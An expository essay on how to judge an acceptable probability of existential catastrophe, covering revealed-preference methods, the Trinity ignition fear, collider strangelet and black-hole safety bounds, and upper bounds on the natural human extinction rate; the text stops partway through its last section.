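# Reference Benchmarks for an Acceptable Probability of Existential Catastrophe

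## What it means to call a probability of catastrophe acceptable

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some human activities may carry a small chance of causing one, and the people who decide whether to allow them need some idea of how small that chance has to be. A common approach is to compare it with the probability of a risk that people already live with or that the law already permits. Three benchmarks recur: the natural risk of extinction, the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War, and regulatory limits on radiation exposure.

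The problem took a concrete form in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to run a new particle collider. Some people feared that collisions between gold nuclei might create an exotic kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Dar and other physicists argued from astronomical observations that the probability of this over the machine's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), a physicist at Cambridge, used the same probability in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, but multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive to get 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He added that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before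 an experiment may proceed.

### Terms

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines risk as having two parts, a likelihood and an effect. Researchers who study catastrophes use much the same definition. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) multiplies the probability of a threat by its expected severity. If every threat would cause human extinction, the risks differ only in probability. But many of the published estimates the paper reviews are for less severe outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation or a very large disaster that most people survive. The paper uses "existential risk" broadly enough to cover all of these, so two probabilities that look comparable may refer to different events.

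A benchmark is an existing risk or rule whose probability people use to judge whether another risk is acceptable. Regulators routinely make such comparisons. According to a document on nuclear risk from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, limits may differ between industries because people accept some hazards more readily than others, but a regulator always has to know how the risks compare.

Risk regulation distinguishes between "acceptable" and "tolerable" risks. An acceptable risk is low enough to need no further action, while a tolerable risk is one that people bear for the sake of a benefit, provided somebody keeps it as low as is reasonable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which applies to sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions. In the top region, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, the operator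 must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), in more detail for higher risks. In the bottom region, where the risk is "broadly acceptable", following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough.

The collider's defenders said that its risk to the world was negligible, rather than that a small risk was tolerable because the knowledge was worth it. As Kent points out, the benefits of an experiment cannot show that its risk is negligible.

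### Three ways to set a limit

The usual classification of methods comes from *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues. They distinguished professional judgement, in which technical experts decide; "bootstrapping", in which analysts use past or natural risks as a guide; and formal analysis, in which analysts add up costs and benefits. They warned mainly that all three involve value judgements. They also held that people accept options that carry risks, rather than risks in themselves, so a risk that is reasonable when the alternatives are bad may be unreasonable when a safer alternative exists.

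Professional judgement settled the matter at Brookhaven. Kent objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen the criteria, with no input from risk professionals or anyone who represented the public. The benchmarks are an attempt to do better, and they are based on two forms of bootstrapping and on weighing costs against benefits.

Revealed preference is the inference that people accept a risk because they have lived with it. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, gave it its best-known form in a 1969 article in *Science*, "Social benefit versus technological risk". Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, set out his reasoning and then tried to reproduce it. Starr assumed that national accident records show consistent patterns in the deaths that the public puts up with, and that these patterns last long enough to guide future decisions. From the records he drew three findings:

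- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk of death from disease seems to act as a psychological yardstick for other risks.
- The risk that people accept grows roughly with the cube of the benefit.

Hardly anybody volunteers for a risk to the whole species, so on Starr's figures such a risk should meet the standard for involuntary risks, which is 1,000 times stricter.

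Starr's figures do not hold up well, however. Otway and Cohen refitted his data and got different results. His cube law came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the mine. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work itself, and once Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for basic services, the remainder rose roughly linearly with risk. For voluntary activities in general, they found that risk grew with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no associated benefit. The other three gave something like a sixth power. The two fitted curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. Starr's estimates of benefit were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but a different and equally reasonable method gave about $100. Otway and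 Cohen concluded that the results depended too heavily on assumptions, though they granted that Starr had qualified his results and that later writers often left the qualifications out.

Better data would not fully fix the method. Accident records count deaths but omit what people believed about the danger, what else they could have chosen, and whether anyone asked them. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argue in *Risk within reason* that society overreacts to some risks and virtually ignores others. If they are right, the present level of a risk may simply be the result of neglect.

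Comparing artificial risks with natural hazards avoids guesswork about what people chose, since nobody chooses natural hazards. A new artificial risk is acceptable by this standard if it is smaller than the natural risks that humanity cannot avoid or, in a stricter version, much smaller. Kent discusses the best-known case, the asteroid test, under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroid impact. This approach rests on the value judgement that natural dangers are a fair standard for dangers people create on purpose, and Kent reports that thoughtful people disagree sharply about it.

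The remaining approach, weighing costs against benefits directly, is appealing because no risk would be worth taking without some benefit. Kent concedes that a physics experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, which could in principle offset a small chance of disaster, though one can imagine unforeseen harms just as easily. The analyst has to put a value on lives, including, for existential catastrophe, the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later. Kent suggests asking whether a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed almost everyone and left the planet habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes is giving great weight to future generations, and cost-benefit analysis cannot determine whether they should.

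### Years, centuries and repeated risks

A probability of catastrophe means little without the period it covers. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 every year, independent of other years. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for a hundred years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. In general, a yearly probability *p* gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years. Multiplying the yearly risk by 100 would give 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can go extinct only once. This shortcut is accurate enough for small risks but greatly overstates large ones, as the first row of this table shows. The last column multiplies the yearly probability by a population of 8 billion.

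| Probability of extinction per year | Probability per century | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00001% | 8 |

A probability that seems acceptable for a single decision can add up to a much larger one if the activity continues for a long time or the same rule covers many projects. Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound, 2 in 100 million over ten years, made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this was wrong. A risk at that bound is 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years adds up to one expected catastrophe, or a 63% chance of at least one. Similarly, a regulator who allows a thousand experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, has accepted a total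 risk of about 1 in 1,000.

It is also unclear how many years of background risk a one-off risk should be compared with. If the background risk is 1 in 100 million per year, a one-off risk of 1 in a million is a hundred times the risk from one year and equal to the risk from a century. Both comparisons are valid, so anyone who applies a yearly benchmark to a one-off decision should say which period they chose and why.

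### Bounds and estimates

The collider figure was a risk bound, an upper limit that the evidence puts on a probability, rather than an estimate of how likely the event actually was. Kent stresses that the physicists' whole analysis was consistent with a true risk of zero, and that the risk was zero if current theory is correct. Familiar safety figures are often bounds too. According to Open University teaching material, when a risk is given as "one in a million" (about 30 seconds in a year), the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero.

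Bounds of this type rest on the absence of effects that observers should have seen by now if the danger were greater than some level. How strict the bound is depends on how much luck one is prepared to assume. A second group of physicists derived bounds for the collider from the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. Kent noted in 2015 that if the danger had been exactly at their stated bounds, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is no real evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would be about three times higher.

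Kent proposes that decision-makers ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the true risk was equal to the bound. If they would not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, and the case for going ahead needs other support.

Beard and colleagues distinguish frequentist probabilities, which are based on how often something has happened, from Bayesian ones, which express a degree of belief that should be revised with new evidence. Human extinction has never happened, so most estimates of its probability are either Bayesian or come from models that link a chain of events that have happened before. Such models can be very fragile. In a dispute over the risk that influenza research might start a pandemic, two groups of researchers used the same simple model and reached probabilities that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

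### One person's risk and everybody's

Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from the hazard, usually per year. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is a tiny risk to each of them, but it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

The individual figure of one in a million is small by the standards of daily life. HSE puts the yearly risk of a fatal accident at work in Great Britain at less than 1 in 100,000, an upper limit ten times higher. Econlib, an economics website, traces the "one in a million" standard to attempts by the US Food and Drug Administration to find a number that was effectively zero, and notes that each of us has about that chance of dying every hour.

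But that last comparison goes wrong when applied to the species instead of one person. A risk of one in a million per hour is about 0.9% a year. People live with that risk of dying, and societies carry on because others are born. If there were a 0.9% chance each year of everyone dying together, the probability of extinction within a century would be about 59%.

Kent's case for counting expected deaths assumes that society should be averse to risk, so that a gamble is no better than its average outcome, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together these premises make a 2-in-100-million chance of killing 6 billion people at least as bad as the certain death of 120. On this view, to call a risk of extinction negligible, one must show that the expected deaths are well below one, which for 8 billion people means a probability far below 1 in 8 billion. Alvaro de Rujula,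 the head of a CERN panel on collider safety, called the multiplication "absurd", but the arithmetic is standard in risk analysis. A critic would do better to attack the premises, for instance by arguing that a certain death wrongs somebody in a way that a remote chance of death does not. The critic would still have to explain why a remote chance of killing everyone deserves no more concern than a remote chance of killing one person.

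### The three benchmarks

The natural extinction rate is the yearly probability of human extinction from causes that do not depend on human technology. Researchers estimate it from the natural record, such as how long humans and related species have survived and how often large asteroids strike. The Cold War benchmark is the probability of nuclear war during the Cold War, which researchers estimate from historical crises and from models that multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to an accidental war. The radiation benchmark is the legal limit on a person's yearly radiation dose, measured in millisieverts (mSv). The limit is based on epidemiology and regulators' judgements, and it comes with a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even below the limit.

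Of these benchmarks, only the natural rate is already a probability of extinction. Humanity might well survive a nuclear war, so using the Cold War as a standard also requires an estimate of how likely such a war would be to end in extinction. The dose limit is even harder to convert into a probability of extinction, because it protects individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule lets one worker run a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of death. Holding the risk to each person constant would permit a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction, while holding expected deaths constant would permit about 1 in 8 trillion. Kent reasoned from expected deaths when he used British rules on nuclear waste, and arrived at a ceiling of about 1 in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵) a year.

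## Early decisions: the Trinity test and the heavy-ion colliders

At least twice, physicists have had to ask whether they could rule out an experiment destroying the world with enough confidence to go ahead. Manhattan Project scientists faced this question before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, and the physicists who built heavy-ion colliders faced it from 1999. Neither group had an agreed limit for the risk, so their statements and decisions are early evidence of what chance of global catastrophe the people in charge have considered acceptable.

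### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942, when about eight physicists were working on bomb theory at Berkeley. One of them was Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, printed in the science journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Edward Teller came into the office one day and asked what a bomb would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy. If a bomb heated the air enough to start this reaction, and the reaction then heated the next layer of air enough to continue, it would spread around the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans raised the same worry.

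J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head Los Alamos, was alarmed. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project who was on holiday there. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602. They asked whether a patch of burning air could keep itself hot. For the fire to spread, the reactions must release energy faster than the hot region loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which radiate as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the surroundings.

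Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions. In their worst case, nuclei that touched always reacted, and every reaction released as much energy as the most dangerous one on their list. Even so, the energy lost exceeded the energy gained at every temperature.

They were worried that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. But the bombs then under consideration could not heat the air that much. According to the report's abstract, reprinted in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, a bomb that could do so would have a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, electrons would lose further energy by colliding with light, which would stop the chain reaction.

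Bethe (1946) made a simpler case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inert material, such as the firing mechanism, makes up most of a bomb's weight and absorbs heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in a star, hydrogen takes millions of years to use up the carbon it reacts with, which is at least 100 trillion times too slow for an explosion. A star can sustain such slow reactions because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small pocket of hot water loses its heat almost at once. Bethe also pointed out that the common elements of air and water are abundant in stars, which would have consumed them if they burned easily. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars also come from theory.

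Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were a little less definite. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They ended by calling for more work, saying the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

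Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, takes that sentence as a sign that the people in charge of Trinity went ahead without knowing the test was safe. But the reference list in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, dates LA-602 to August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so its closing words are poor evidence of what anyone believed in July 1945. Bethe told Horgan that the matter was "absolutely clear" before the test and that the thought of igniting the air never occurred to him as he watched. David Hawkins, in an official technical history written in 1947, also credited the calculations with settling the question. But both men gave their accounts when they already knew that the air had not ignited, and Bethe conceded that the question was never settled in Compton's mind.

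In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the scare in an article, and a US government official asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to check the problem again. By then experimenters had measured the nitrogen reactions near the relevant energies. Batzel, the laboratory's director, reported a simulation of 375 megatons released in a small fraction of a microsecond, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the source. In a simulated sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, the reactions added 0.006% to the energy of a 500-megaton source. Batzel concluded that ignition of the air or the sea was "completely impossible".

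### Compton's "three in a million"

The public learned of the fear mainly through the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage that Inside Science quotes, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". She added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued.

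This figure is not based on any known calculation. LA-602 gives no probability and, as Kent points out, contains no results from which anyone could derive one. It compares the rates of energy gain and loss. If losses exceed gains by a factor of 1.6, the reaction dies out, but that factor is not a probability. To turn it into one, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely their inputs were to be wrong by that much, which the report does not attempt.

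Bethe explained the number in different ways over the years. In 1976, in a reply to Dudley's article, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was impossible rather than a matter of probabilities. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, so the fear was still on Compton's mind when he gave the interview. In 2000, when Kent asked him through a colleague, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". These explanations differ on whether the number came from Buck or Compton, but Bethe did not attribute it to a calculation in any of them.

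Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did make the statement, because it made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity and he could easily have corrected it, but Kent knows of no correction. This inference is fair but not strong, because people often leave errors in Sunday supplements uncorrected.

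Compton's position, as Buck reports it, is also inconsistent. He says it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run the chance" of ending mankind. Taken literally, this rules out any chance, but his threshold allows nearly three in a million. Later writers confused the figure further. Dudley presented the threshold as the actual probability of disaster, and Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

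The figure still matters because it is a threshold, and people with authority over such decisions have rarely stated one. If the report is right, a senior scientist on the Manhattan Project thought that a real risk of about 3 in a million was roughly the most the world should bear. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so this comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent notes that the readers of 1959 do not seem to have minded. (The physicist Max Tegmark has since named a "Compton constant" after the episode, for the probability of losing control of advanced AI.)

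Compton, however, was judging a wartime weapons project at a time when the Allies feared that Germany would build the bomb first. His threshold reflects a very large supposed benefit, so someone who accepted the threshold could still demand a much lower risk from a peacetime physics experiment.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The next scares came from particle colliders, and physicists answered them with a new kind of argument. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether empty space might not be in its most stable state, so that a powerful enough collision might tip it into a more stable one and destroy everything. They based their argument on the natural collisions of cosmic rays, the fast particles that cross space, rather than trying to prove from theory that the disaster could not happen. According to Kent, they showed that an artificial collision was considerably less likely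 to trigger the disaster than natural collisions were to have triggered it already, somewhere close enough to have reached us.

The scenario at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) involved strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would contain a third type, the strange quark, and a small lump of it is called a strangelet. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive. A negatively charged one would attract them and could absorb them, growing each time. Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for this to destroy the Earth:

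- Stable strange matter exists.
- Strangelets with a negative charge can be stable too.
- Collisions between gold nuclei at RHIC can make negative strangelets that last for some time.
- Such a strangelet survives the knocks that slow it down in surrounding matter.
- It then fuses with nuclei and keeps growing until it has consumed the planet.

Physicists generally find the theoretical case against the first three convincing. The theoretical argument for safety depends on that case, because the last two would be plausible if the first three were true.

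Two groups looked for evidence that depended less heavily on that theory. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from the cosmic rays that have struck it for 4.5 billion years. Some cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, so they repeat the RHIC experiment naturally when they hit heavy nuclei in the Moon's surface. Suppose the Moon has been through the equivalent of 100,000 ten-year runs of RHIC. If each run had a 1-in-100,000 chance of making a killer strangelet, about one should have formed there by now. If the chance were much greater, many should have formed, and the Moon would no longer exist. The Moon's survival therefore limits the risk from one run to roughly 1 in 100,000.

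Cosmic-ray collisions on the Moon are not an exact match for those in a collider. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so a new strangelet might be moving slowly. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the strangelet would move fast and might break up before it stopped. The Moon could therefore have survived even if slow strangelets were deadly. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues calculated separate bounds for different assumptions about how strangelets form and move, and the strictest and loosest differ by a factor of 500,000.

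Dar and colleagues instead used the rate of supernovae. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, where some of the products would move slowly. Strangelets from these collisions could drift into stars and convert them into strange matter, releasing energy that would look like a supernova. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, which limits how often this can happen. This method avoids the problem of speed but assumes that strangelets last long enough to reach a star.

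Kent collected the resulting bounds for a ten-year run. The last column below multiplies each bound by the world population at the time, about 6 billion.

| Evidence and assumptions | Highest probability of catastrophe over ten years | Highest expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, intermediate assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
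| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |

In the "slow" case the Earth might last up to a billion years, so the figure of 12,000 assumes that the population stays the same. Only the least cautious bound based on the Moon brings the expected deaths below one. Kent argues that even this bound is inadequate unless one treats a chance of about 1 in 8 of killing one person as negligible.

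### Claims for the bounds, and their withdrawal

Both groups first presented these bounds as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues wrote that the experiments would not endanger the planet "beyond reasonable doubt". Busza, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance". In their first version, the Moon bounds were ten times weaker than in the table, so the most cautious bound was 1 in 10,000, which allowed up to 600,000 expected deaths. They said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

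They also wrongly described the supernova bound of 2 in 100 million as 100 million times lower than safety required. That would make two catastrophes per ten-year run, or one every five years, acceptable.

Kent suggested in 2015 how such able physicists might have gone wrong. They had reasoned that if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This rules out near-certain disaster, which nobody feared, but not a small risk. If the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. Kent guesses that the physicists overlooked this because e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ looked too small for any rescaling to matter.

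After Kent criticized the paper, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues revised it. They tightened the Moon bounds tenfold, removed the reassuring descriptions and stated that they were not trying to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit". They also accepted that some further pessimistic assumptions could invalidate the bounds, and put more weight on the theoretical case, which they considered sufficient on its own.

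Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but not an adequate public one. As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the paper's first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have them reauthorised, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original paper. The public had heard that the bounds showed the experiment was safe, but the revised argument relied on theory.

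### Is it absurd to multiply?

The criticism depends on multiplying the probability by the world's population, which Alvaro de Rujula calls "absurd". Suppose a factory released a pollutant that gave each of 6 billion people a separate 2-in-100-million chance of dying. Each person could reasonably ignore the risk, because Kent compares a risk of this size to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But about 120 people would die, and the chance of no deaths would be e⁻¹²⁰, or effectively zero. Multiplying the probability by the population would not be absurd in this case.

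A collider whose risk equals the bound exposes each person to exactly the same risk as the factory. The only difference is that the collider would kill either everyone or no one. Anyone who accepts the multiplication for the factory but rejects it for the collider must therefore believe that a risk becomes less serious when the deaths would all happen together. Most people would say it becomes more serious, since the factory would leave almost all of humanity alive and the collider might leave no one.

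A better reason for doubt is that expected values can mislead when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are vast. Häggström compares such calculations to Pascal's Wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. He suggests that crossing a street may have more than a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. The collider bounds are far higher, and the most cautious, 1 in 100,000, is in a range where safety regulators routinely act. For an activity with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, Häggström says that the 8,000 expected deaths need "very serious weight", although he would not forbid the activity on that calculation alone.

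The figures of 120 and 60,000 are only upper bounds on expected deaths, and a physicist with good theoretical grounds to rule out killer strangelets should expect none. But then the reassurance comes from the theory, and the bound adds little. Kent used his multiplication to test the narrower claim that the bounds were enough by themselves, and his argument against it succeeds, as the later withdrawal suggests.

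Kent also denied that a stricter standard would have made the experiment impossible. He thought more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds considerably before the full run. He wanted scientists and the public to agree on acceptable bounds in advance, and people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Without such an agreement, people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed improvised standards after the bounds had been calculated, such as the asteroid test.

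### The Large Hadron Collider reviews

The same questions arose at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as it built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar and colleagues had also calculated bounds for its heavy-ion experiment, but Kent notes that even they considered these inadequate. CERN commissioned a safety study from Blaizot and colleagues, published in 2003 as *Study of Potentially Dangerous Events During Heavy-Ion Collisions at the LHC*. They considered strangelets, microscopic black holes and magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole), and found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

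Ellis and colleagues updated the study in 2008, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Their general argument was again that such collisions already happen in nature without catastrophe. Some cosmic rays collide at higher energies than the LHC can reach, and they have been striking the Earth, the Sun and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

Black holes needed more care, as strangelets had, because one made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers answered that, according to standard theory, such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. They added that if the theory were wrong and the black holes were stable, cosmic rays would also have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and these stars have survived.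 For strangelets, the reviewers used data from RHIC, whose collisions had produced particles in the proportions that simple thermal models predict. On those models, the LHC was unlikely to make strangelets.

The case was stronger than the one for RHIC in 1999, because the answer on black holes did not depend on a single theory. But the reviewers concluded that there was no conceivable danger, without saying how small a probability would have been acceptable. This avoided the trouble over "a comfortable margin of error", though it left Kent's question about limits unanswered.

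### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) used the LHC as their test case in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about very small probabilities of very large disasters. They pointed out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

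P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The expert supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a calculation puts the risk at 1 in a billion, that such calculations contain a serious flaw one time in 1,000, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if this one were flawed. The second half of the formula then contributes 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Lowering the calculated risk would barely change the total.

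A flaw in the collider's safety argument would not mean that disaster was likely. If strangelets cannot exist, an error in the cosmic-ray calculation does not change that. But P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, has to be estimated by judgement, and a difference of a few powers of ten can decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that yielded more than twice the predicted energy because the designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The collider debate provides other examples, including the claim that a risk 100 million times higher would have been safe. The journal version of Kent's critique also overstated the most cautious Moon bound by a factor of two, which he corrected only in 2015. The error did not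 affect his conclusion, but the peer reviewers missed it.

Independent arguments help because they would all have to fail for the safety case to fail. The two answers on black holes are independent in this way. The case for RHIC benefited less because, as Kent observed, the astronomical bounds relied on theoretical assumptions about strangelets. If the theory were wrong, the bounds might be wrong too, so one could not simply multiply the two chances of error. Pessimistic assumptions also help, and they are the main strength of LA-602. Because it was not known how readily nitrogen reacts, LA-602 used rates that were likely to be far too high.

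In 1946 Bethe granted that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was wrong on some point that mattered. He thought the danger of nuclear war was immeasurably greater, but he did not give a number for either. Anyone who sets a numerical limit has to estimate that remote chance. Kent derived a ceiling of 1 in a quadrillion per year from radiation rules. If a safety argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, meeting that ceiling would require the yearly risk of disaster, given the flaw, to be below about 1 in a trillion.

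## Measuring the natural risk of human extinction

Bethe and the collider physicists could point to the stars and the Moon, which had survived the processes people feared. Humanity's own survival provides similar evidence about natural risks. People have always faced natural hazards, so the length of the human past limits how high the natural extinction rate could plausibly be.

The record of human survival reflects the risk from all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones, because an unknown hazard can kill people as easily as a known one. The alternative is to list the natural hazards, estimate how likely each one is to kill everybody, and add up the results. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) point out in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that such a list may leave out hazards nobody has discovered.

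### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *m*, the chance of surviving for *T* years is (1 − *m*)ᵀ, which is very close to e⁻ᵐᵀ when *m* is small. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so *T* is roughly 200,000.

If the natural risk of extinction had been 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been about 1 in 10⁸⁷. That chance would have been a little under 1 in a million at a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, 10% at 1 in 87,000, and 82% at 1 in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

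Such a bound comes from setting the chance of survival to the lowest value you find believable, *L*, and solving for the risk, which gives *m* ≈ ln(1/*L*)/*T*. With *T* = 200,000, an *L* of 10% gives a risk of 1 in 87,000 (2.3/200,000), and an *L* of 1 in a million gives about 1 in 14,500 (13.8/200,000).

The 10% is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000. The chance that the rate is at least that high also depends on how plausible high rates seemed beforehand. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would also put this chance at 10%. Someone who already thought low rates were more plausible, perhaps because large asteroids rarely strike, would put it lower.

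The choice of *L* matters as much here as it did for the colliders. The Moon bounds allowed for a 37% chance of survival, and the same convention would turn 200,000 years of human survival into a bound of 1 in 200,000 per year.

A single best guess is also possible. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) uses an engineering formula for systems that have never failed, which puts the yearly probability of failure at 1/(3*n*) after *n* years without one. For humanity's 200,000 years this gives 1 in 600,000, a rate at which humanity would have had a 72% chance of surviving until now. The result depends entirely on the length of the record, so the same formula gives about 4 in 1,000 for the 77 years that nuclear weapons had existed when Baum wrote.

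The assumption of a constant risk is less restrictive than it looks. Fossil evidence suggests that extinction risk is roughly constant for many groups of species, and if the risk to humans did vary, the bound still applies to its average over the period. Technology and a larger population have probably made people safer from some hazards, in which case the bound is higher than necessary. The bound fails only if natural hazards are more dangerous to people now than they were in the past.

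### Older ancestors and other species

The upper bound on natural extinction risk is inversely proportional to how long humanity has survived, so it depends on when one starts counting. A fossil from Morocco may push the origin of modern humans back to 315,000 years ago, although its skull has some more primitive features. One could also start counting from the split with the Neanderthals or from the first members of the genus *Homo*.

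| Starting point | Years of survival | Rate probably below (10% chance of survival) | Rate almost certainly below (1 in a million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

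The last row needs an extra assumption because a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. The record of the genus therefore puts an upper bound on the risk that every human species would die out, but the risk to any one species may have been higher.

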